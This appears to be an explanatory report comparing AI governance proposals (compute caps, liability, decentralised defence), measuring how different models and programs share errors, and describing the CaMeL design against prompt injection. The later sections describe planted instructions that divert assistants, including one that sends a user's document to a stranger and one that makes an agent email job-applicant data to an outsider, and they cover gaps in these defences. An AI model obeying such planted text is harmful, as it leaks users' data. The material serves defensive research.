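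- It could prove its location by answering signed messages. If the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because light cannot travel further and back in that time.

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same rate held for the most capable models, a result that took 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would take about 10²⁵ in 2030, the threshold at which he proposes that a model would only have to be reported, and about 10²³ in 2035. A regulator could lower the cap, but would then have to supervise ever smaller groups of machines. Aguirre expects that rules based on measured capability or risk might have to replace the caps.

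Liability could start sooner, since it requires no detailed technical standards. For systems with all three properties, Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Liability would also be joint and several. Suppose one company trains an agent, a second runs it on its servers, and a third connects it to a hospital's pharmacy, where it orders the wrong drug. The patient could recover the full amount from any of the three, leaving the companies to divide the cost. Companies could avoid these rules by showing that their system was small, weak, narrow, passive or adequately controlled.

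This gives companies a reason to build bounded systems, but the incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds what a company is worth. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of being sued for the rest does not deter it. Aguirre would add personal liability for executives, in some cases criminal, and let judges halt dangerous projects. He concludes that liability should not be the main tool against large-scale risks and that regulators must eventually license the most capable systems before anyone builds them.

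### Buterin's case for decentralised defence

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc, or "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", in 2023. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that defence and decentralisation support each other. Small communities can protect themselves when defence is easy, so they have less need of a powerful ruler. If attack is easy instead, he expects fighting until the strongest party takes charge. He contrasts democratic Switzerland with a medieval castle, whose lord both protected and ruled the people around it.

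Decentralisation helps defence because a central authority can itself be a source of danger. Buterin points to Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. He also suggests that research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic. That claim is disputed, but his argument does not depend on it, because when everyone relies on one authority, its mistakes affect them all.

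The connection is weaker where defence needs coordination. If a hundred towns each run their own disease surveillance, an outbreak can start in the worst-run town and spread to the rest. Buterin's argument is most convincing for defences that work whatever the neighbours do. He groups his examples by the kind of threat:

| Domain | How an AI or an enemy might attack | Buterin's examples of defence |
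|---|---|---|
| Biological | release a new disease | clean indoor air, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines |
| Computers | break into machines | formally verified software, secure chips, programs confined to their own part of a machine |
| Information | win people's trust, or turn them against each other | Community Notes (corrections that users add to social media posts), prediction markets |
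| Physical | cut off central supplies | solar power and batteries |

Buterin illustrates the biological defences with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring had stopped two earlier outbreaks but fails to stop this one. Within a day of the virus being identified, an update lets pocket air testers detect it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility can follow open instructions to make a vaccine. Air filters already slow the spread, and 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The disease disappears after two months.

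An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If the 60% who follow the advice pass on nothing, they cut transmission to 40% of its previous level, which is enough only if filtering has already brought the average below 2.5. If following the advice only halves what they pass on, filtering must bring the average below about 1.4. So filtering has to provide much of the reduction in transmission. Filters are also the most robust part of the plan because they can remove a virus without recognising it, whereas a faulty update could make every air tester miss the virus at once.

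### Openness and how to pay for it

Buterin wants people to be able to check defensive technology for themselves. He complains that the leading projects in vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and anti-ageing medicine are proprietary, which damages public trust and encourages teams to defeat each other. Defences that depend on personal data need privacy protections as well as open code. In his pandemic scenario, thousands of people share readings from their air testers. They protect their privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data, and differential privacy, which adds noise so that published results reveal little about any one person.

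Few people could check that such tools work. In Buterin's example, the user's own AI assistant checks the formal proofs, running open-source software on the user's machine. The user then doesn't have to trust the organisation that collects the data, but still has to trust the assistant and the machine. The hardware also has to be verified, because a chip can leak data even if the program is correct. Buterin counts secure hardware among the technologies that are improving.

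Open projects are often hard to fund, since anyone can use the result without paying. Buterin's latest answer, deep funding, divides decisions about what to fund between people and AI. People give poor answers when asked directly what a project is worth to humanity. In one study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Deep funding instead asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Each juror answers a small random sample of these questions. Competing AI models answer all of them, and the system distributes money according to the weighted mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This lets jurors decide what counts as valuable without answering every question, and the models' owners cannot easily predict which answers the jurors will check.

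### Where the proposals conflict

The two men agree on more than their labels suggest. Buterin also recommends building AI as tools for now rather than as highly autonomous agents. They disagree mainly about who should have access to powerful models.

Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety rules, because he assumes that someone will remove any safeguard that can be removed. He also doubts that openness would spread power, and points out in *Engineering the future* that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. He prefers public or non-profit developers, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. All of these would still answer to a central regulator, the kind of authority Buterin worries about.

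Open designs for vaccines and air filters are largely uncontroversial, since attackers gain little from them. It is harder to decide whether to openly release a model that finds software flaws, because it would help attackers as well as defenders. Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway. If he is wrong, he and Aguirre will disagree about how to handle these models, because Buterin prefers openness and Aguirre prefers control.

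They also disagree about who should pay for harm. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to attack a power company, and the agent takes over a hospital's computers to do it. Aguirre would hold the agent's developer and the company hosting it responsible. Buterin prefers to start with the user, who decides what the AI does, and adds its deployers and developers because many users could not pay. He also suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable. The hospital would then have a reason to secure its computers even if nobody identified the attacker, but it could also face a ruinous bill for an attack it lacked the money or expertise to prevent.

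### Competition and enforcement

Gwern's argument that competition favours agents also applies to tool AI. Aguirre concedes that modular systems may take more engineering effort than one huge network, and relies on the caps to make them the practical choice. His plan therefore depends on the leading countries enforcing the same limits, not on tools winning a free competition.

Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, and then sign an agreement with inspections. By his account, great powers have sometimes given up technologies they did not want, but others have rarely stopped them from getting the ones they wanted. His plan therefore depends on whether governments believe that AGI would take power away from them. To illustrate that loss of power, he asks them to imagine a chief executive whose whole staff works a hundred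 times faster than she does. A government that expected to keep control for even a year or two might still decide that the military advantage was worth the risk.

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, also depends on decisive government action. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Defensive technology does not need such an agreement. A hospital with clean air and secure computers is safer whatever other countries do. But defensive technology takes time to build, and Buterin says the best criticism of his earlier essay was that there might not be enough time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, defenders cannot count on decades of gradual improvement. He therefore accepts liability rules and, if these prove too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing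 power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

Under Buterin's scheme, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. One permit would cover every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its own military. However, a regulator could not stop a dangerous training run while leaving a medical service running, as it could with Aguirre's licences, which could be issued selectively.

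The single permit would also create a common-cause failure, because one missed signature would stop systems worldwide. If each of the three bodies independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a signature in any week, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be about 14% (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶). A grace period would reduce this risk but would also delay a real emergency stop.

Buterin is wary of rules that fit only the technology of the day. SB 1047, a California bill, covered models that cost over $100 million to train. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, while other developers shifted spending from training models to running them. Aguirre's limit on running speed addresses that shift but not cheaper training. Buterin regards his own pause as temporary too, because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers within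 five years.

### Unequal protection

Petrini and Erkers include a "resilience inequality" in the d/acc scenario. Wealthy communities buy backup systems that last for days, while poorer regions remain exposed when the grid fails. How serious this is depends on the kind of defence. A battery mostly protects its owner, while an air filter in a school protects everyone who comes in and, by slowing an outbreak, people who never do. Computer security works similarly, because attackers can use one badly protected machine to reach others. Where protection spills over, richer communities have a selfish reason to help pay for poorer ones. They have no such reason to pay for batteries, so public funding would have to come from a sense of fairness or from a government able to tax.

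Tool AI creates a different inequality, between the few organisations with licences for the most capable systems and everyone else. Dividend funds would share the profits but not the control. The public ownership and democratic oversight that Aguirre proposes would also share some of the control, as long as the institutions responsible remained independent of the companies they supervised.

### Tool AI as an interim arrangement

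The tool AI report claims that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a tool AI future, "at least for the near term". This surprised a reader, because only one of 39 people had voted to ban AI agents in a survey he ran on the Effective Altruism Forum. A member of the project replied under the Foresight Institute's launch post that people saw tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and that they might have reacted differently to a permanent limit. They valued it because society could still develop AGI later, when it was better prepared. The interviews therefore support delaying AGI much more than banning it permanently.

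An interim arrangement needs some way to end. Aguirre would wait for a deep scientific understanding of AI and a worldwide discussion, but governments could dispute indefinitely whether those conditions had been met. Buterin hopes that closer connections between brains and computers will eventually join people and superintelligent machines, but that goal provides no test of readiness. Chips and algorithms would keep improving under a cap, so the longer it held, the larger the jump in capability could be when someone lifted or evaded it.

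How people use the delay therefore matters, and this is the best reason to combine the two plans. Erkers discussed combining them in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). Aguirre's caps could give people time to build Buterin's defences, and governments could relax the caps according to how well those defences performed in tests. A test might measure how quickly laboratories can produce a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus, or how often hired attackers can break into hospitals' computers.

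## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second checker helps only when the first one fails and the second does not. Drexler's open agency therefore depends on checkers that fail in different cases, as does any team of agents that reviews its own work. Designers often use models from different companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Software engineers had a similar hope for programs written by different programmers, and tested it decades before language models existed.

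### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's output. Some engineers assumed that the programs would fail independently, so they argued that each could be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with the others. The program reads radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's version had to pass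 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently, about a tenth of the actual number. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 71 times, and the same two California programs failed with it each time, so distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures.

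Four students made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false once a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' mathematics, not the specification. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, testing each program separately makes the remaining errors more alike across programs.

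The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers were inexperienced. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be much less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. There were 429 joint failures, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake appeared in all three languages and with several of the coding tools. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs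 used the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points form a long, flat triangle.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million across all possible trios of programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting a single program that accounted for over half of all the failures. Voting removed most of the individual mistakes but had almost no effect on the shared one. About 32% of the trios still failed, on average about 416 times each, and none failed more than 419 times.

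### Agreement on wrong answers

Two models can get the same question wrong, and they may also give the same wrong answer. If one model is a critic that can only accept or reject, getting the same questions wrong is already a problem. In a vote, giving the same wrong answer is worse, because if the wrong answers differ, the right one may still get the most votes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models that answered 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. In a third dataset,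 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

Kim and colleagues looked for features that predict whether two models agree on their errors. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Coming from the same company added only 2 points on Helm and had no clear effect for the CVs. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models did. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get a more similar pair than one who picks two mediocre models from the same company.

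One possible reason is that accurate models make few errors, and many of those are on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

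Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, more accurate models scored too low, and less accurate models scored too high because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. A company that replaces human reviewers with a model judge may therefore record a lower error rate without its customers noticing any improvement.

### Correlated forecasts

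In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between GPT-4o's and Claude's errors was 0.82, and the correlations for the other two pairs of models were 0.75 and 0.74.

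All the questions had closed by the time the models answered, some as early as 2019, so the training data may have contained the answers. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and extremely confident. Removing those questions only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may be either more alike or less alike.

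A bigger problem is that both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome, so they can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them independently pick probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors correlate at 0.86 (0.25/0.29), because both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it does not. High correlations like Spiro's therefore do not show that the models reason alike.

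Consulting all three models improves accuracy only a little. When the errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good, unbiased forecasts reduces the squared error by about 15%, compared with two thirds if the errors were uncorrelated. Spiro's models also all overestimated the chance of "yes", a bias that averaging cannot remove.

### The choice of baseline

The claim that models agree too much assumes some normal amount of agreement. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that excess agreement between models can appear or disappear depending on which baseline researchers choose and which models they include. They question the baseline used in the leaderboard study, which Nikhil Garg also worked on.

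The simplest baseline uses only accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they should both be right or both be wrong by chance on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the questions. Suppose two models answer 200 yes-or-no questions. Both get the 100 easy ones right. On the 100 hard ones, each is right half the time, independently of the other, so each model scores 75% overall.

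| | Expected from accuracy alone | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 112.5 | 125 |
| Both wrong | 12.5 | 25 |
| Total agreement | 125 | 150 |

The models agree on 25 more questions than would be expected from their accuracy alone, and they fail together twice as often as expected. But they show no excess agreement when the baseline accounts for question difficulty.

Jo and colleagues made this correction to the two leaderboards, estimating each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But their second experiment shows that the correction can hide a shared blind spot. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, any question that all of them missed counted as hard, and the models looked independent. When they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions, the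 correlation came back. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

Jo and colleagues advise researchers to justify a baseline in advance, try several and explain any differences. On the Hugging Face data, the models still clustered by developer and model family more than by subject skill, so some shared failure there is real. On the Helm data, which covers a less varied set of models, they cannot tell whether the shared failure is real.

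Anyone relying on the two models in the example still faces 25 joint failures, whichever baseline is used. Knight and Leveson had made the same point about programs, that joint failures matter in operation whatever their cause. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports measurements from the cooperative card game Hanabi. Differences in difficulty and accuracy explained most of the correlation between errors, but those differences alone would still lead one to expect 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as if errors were independent.

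The right remedy depends on why models make the same mistake. If a scan is too blurred for any model to read, a model from a new supplier will not help, but a second scan might. If one family of models misreads a certain kind of scan, another family may read it correctly.

### Finding or training models that differ

Testing every combination of models on every task takes a lot of work, so an easier way to predict which models fail together would be useful. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict this from the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then compressed the answers separately and in pairs. Two texts share patterns if they shrink much more when compressed together. To remove similarities that come only from using the same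 characters, Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison on scrambled answers and subtracted the similarity this accounted for.

Pairs of models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and for similarity of meaning, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar.

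A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a better team. For now, their measure could help a designer shorten a list of candidates, but the designer would still need to test those candidates on the task.

Another approach is to train models to fail separately. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how far this is possible with one dataset. They distinguish errors caused by the data from errors caused by random choices during training. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, and a hospital trains on 1,000 records. There is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the records include no patient with the condition. If they include none, ten models trained on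 them will probably all miss it. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, avoid this need for more data.

Errors from random choices are easier to reduce. If a different random start would often have given the right answer, several runs on the same data are unlikely to all fail. Cohen and colleagues can guarantee this for training methods whose answers stay stable across datasets, but such methods need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues usually prefer to split the data and train each model on a different part. Each model then learns from fewer examples, but an unrepresentative part misleads only one model.

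These results concern yes-or-no classification and the chance that every model fails. They are more relevant to a system where one correct checker can stop an error than to one that takes a majority vote. Splitting training data between models is also difficult with language models, because their developers have already trained them on much of the same public text. Even if a hospital trains two models further on different records, it cannot undo that earlier training.

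*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar division when 15 models made rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question scattered almost independently around its average error, so averaging them removed the scatter. But the average errors of different models correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of outliers. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

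### Measuring joint failure

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls different supplier names weak evidence that models are independent, because companies train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and use the same tests. It cites research in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent. In that research, the choice of models mattered far more than the prompts.

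A designer can run every candidate model on cases from the task that have trusted answers, and record which models fail on each case. Suppose a hospital's main model gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. The hospital wants a second model to check it, and a doctor will decide whenever the two disagree.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's own errors | 40 | 80 |
| Errors shared with the main model | 30 | 10 |
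| Disagreements for the doctor | 30 | 110 |

Checker B makes twice as many errors as checker A but leaves only a third as many unnoticed. It also sends the doctor 80 more cases, which the hospital may or may not be able to handle. If errors were independent, we would expect two shared errors for A and four for B, so choosing on accuracy alone would have led to the wrong checker. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) extends this idea to larger groups, choosing members by modelling their joint errors.

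In larger groups, correlated errors also limit how much adding judges helps. By a standard formula, n equally good judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ give as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.4, ten judges give as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 2.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a limit of this kind and estimates the correlations from cases with trusted answers.

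Even correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on six of 200 hard questions (3%), while a statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation predicted one (0.5%). The paper warns that its simplest calculation overstates the gap, and six questions is a small sample, but a gap remained when only one model per company was included. The safest course is to count how often the whole group fails under the rule it will use, whether that is a vote, a veto or referral to a person.

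People can make the same mistakes as the models. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release resembled the models' biases across five subjects, though five subjects are too few to be sure. A hospital that relies on doctors to settle disagreements should test them alongside the models.

Estimating the rate of rare joint failures takes many test cases. Ten joint failures in 1,000 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a designer needs about 3,000 cases without a single joint failure. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.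 The designer also has to use fresh cases for the final test, because the group of models that did best in selection may have been partly lucky. The test has to be repeated when a supplier updates a model.

Ordinary test cases also show little about whether the models will fail together under prompt injection, so the test should include deliberate attacks on the whole group. An attacker may still find an attack that the designer missed.

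## CaMeL: an assistant that keeps untrusted text away from its decisions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that limits what a model can do if planted text fools it. This protection does not depend on a model noticing the attack. Using several different models as checkers also makes an attacker's work harder, but at least one of them still has to notice the attack.

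### Planted text in the meeting notes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. An ordinary assistant adds the notes to the same text as the user's request. If someone has inserted a sentence in the notes telling the assistant to use another address, the assistant may obey it.

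In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) blames prompt injection on this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. A language model receives both as one stream, and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow instructions in one part while treating another part only as information. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data.

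Many defences add another model to screen incoming text. Willison objects that a screen that catches 99% of attacks fails by computer security standards, because attackers will search for the 1% it misses. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites tests in which human attackers got past all 12 defences tested.

### Least privilege and object capabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives the standard statement of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. This is hard to apply to an assistant because its task changes with every request. It may need to email Bob today and an accountant tomorrow, so its owner lets it email anyone. The sentence planted in the text it reads can then misuse that permission without needing another.

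Object capabilities allow finer control. With them, a program can use an object only if it holds a reference to it, and the reference itself grants permission. A program given a reference to one file can open that file but has no way to request another.

Dennis and Van Horn described capability-based security in 1966. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that techniques of this kind would largely protect computers from attack if society could rebuild its software on them. Existing software is worth trillions of dollars, so they suggest growing secure systems inside it, much as building codes make owners reinforce old houses against earthquakes when they renovate.

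CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its capabilities are tags that record where a piece of data came from and who may read it. A separate policy determines which actions may use the data.

### The request, step by step

CaMeL builds on a design proposed two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named slots, and the privileged model can issue a command such as "send the contents of slot 1" without receiving them.

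Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out a gap in this arrangement. In Bob's case, the quarantined model finds the address. A planted sentence can change its answer, and the privileged model will send the document to whatever address is in the slot. CaMeL therefore also tracks where the address came from:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
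2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the notes but does not show them to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model and asks for an email address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes strict checks on the form of such answers, so the quarantined model cannot return a paragraph of instructions in place of an address.
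4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the notes. Anything it computes from the address inherits that tag.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter consults the policy. A typical policy allows the email if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise asks the user to approve it.

The planted sentence can still make the quarantined model return a stranger's address. But it cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any part of the system read the notes. The stranger's address fails the policy check, so the assistant checks with the user instead of leaking the data.

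CaMeL splits the orchestrator's job in two. A privileged model decides what to do without reading any untrusted text, and simple software carries out the decision. The privileged and quarantined models differ in what they are allowed to do, so they could be copies of the same model without weakening the protection. The quarantined model can also be smaller and cheaper, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program. Willison adds that it could run on the user's own device, so the company supplying the privileged model would never receive the notes.

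### What planted text can still do

CaMeL protects the plan better than the data that pass through it. If the planted sentence changes the document's name instead of the address, Bob may receive the wrong document, if the policy allows him to read it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can rewrite the whole message, though it cannot change the recipient. In a hospital, a false summary of a patient's record could do serious harm even if the assistant took no forbidden action.

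Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and users who are asked for approval too often may start agreeing to everything. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to think through. He also mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

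The tracking also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, because CaMeL does not tag the values that the skipped step would have changed. CaMeL also restarts blocked programs from outside the part of the system it tracks. Whether a program was blocked can depend on a secret, so repeated restarts could reveal that secret piece by piece. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes CaMeL's security as argued from its design, not proved, and CaMeL's creators called formal proof a crucial direction for further work.

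Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language to close these gaps. They produced a computer-checked proof that changing a secret cannot change what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The same theorem limits how untrusted data can influence trusted results. Programmers can override that limit, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find. Even so, attacks on an agent written in the language succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Such a proof covers only the information flows that the labels describe, and a policy may still permit something harmful.

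### Security and completed tasks

AgentDojo tests whether planted text can divert assistants from tasks such as banking. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended it to systems of several agents and ran it with five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The CaMeL agents had no policies, so the improvement came from fixing the plan in advance. Ilia Shumailov worked on both this study and CaMeL, so the test is not fully independent.

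*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a less favourable comparison on the original AgentDojo. It tests CaMeL and another defence, Progent, against its own system, which lets the model choose each action after seeing the previous action's result.

| System | Successful attacks (of 629) | Tasks completed under attack (of 629) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 195 (31%) | 29 (30%) |
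| Progent | 24 | 337 (54%) | 59 (61%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 356 (57%) | 59 (61%) |

CaMeL completed about half as many ordinary tasks as either rival. A competing system's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The security figures do not clearly establish whether CaMeL or SecureClaw is more secure. If they were equally secure, there would still be a one in eight chance that all four successful attacks were against the same system. No successes in 629 attempts is also compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.5%.

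Garby and colleagues found a similar effect on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. Their own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. So strict tracking does not have to reduce task completion that much, at least in banking.

A plan written in advance suits Bob's request, which has predictable steps, better than a task like finding the cause of a software fault, where the assistant has to decide what to open next from what it has just read. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests several defences on tasks that change along the way. With any of the defences tested on it, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed far fewer tasks than it did without one. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53% on AgentDyn, and the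 success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. Good AgentDojo scores may therefore exaggerate how well a defence would work in everyday use.

CaMeL may reduce task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, in their extended version, the reduction shrank as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest. The main extra computation is a call to the quarantined model each time the program has to extract something from untrusted text.

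The attacks in these tests may also be too easy. *CapLite* (2026) cites the criticism that researchers have not tested defences that sit outside the model against attackers who adapt to them. An attacker who knows that the plan is fixed would target the data, where CaMeL depends on its policies for protection.

### When one protected assistant instructs another

An agent can use other agents as tools, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants. The orchestrator gets the records from a database agent, has them summarised, and asks a notification agent to send the summary. All three agents use CaMeL, but somebody has planted an instruction in the database.

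The database agent and the orchestrator treat the records as untrusted, and their plans do not change. But the orchestrator pastes the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model reads the whole message as a trusted request. The model writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to an outsider.

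Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, every system of this kind has the weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data. To fix this, they give agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. Data keeps its tags when it passes between agents. In their tests, this cut the rate of successful attacks from 0.2% to 0.0%. The average gain is small, but the example shows that an attack aimed at the boundary between agents can succeed.

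The failure resembles the one at the shop in the opening section, where the payment module accepted a wrong price because the interface did not check it. Here the interface lost the information that the text was untrusted. A designer who buys protected agents from several suppliers has to check that they all preserve the tags.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include Debenedetti, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They suggest restricting an agent to what a particular job needs. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute", one of six designs that follow this rule.

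| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | A model lists its actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the details of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a simple answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
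| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | Change the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | A model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change values inside the program |
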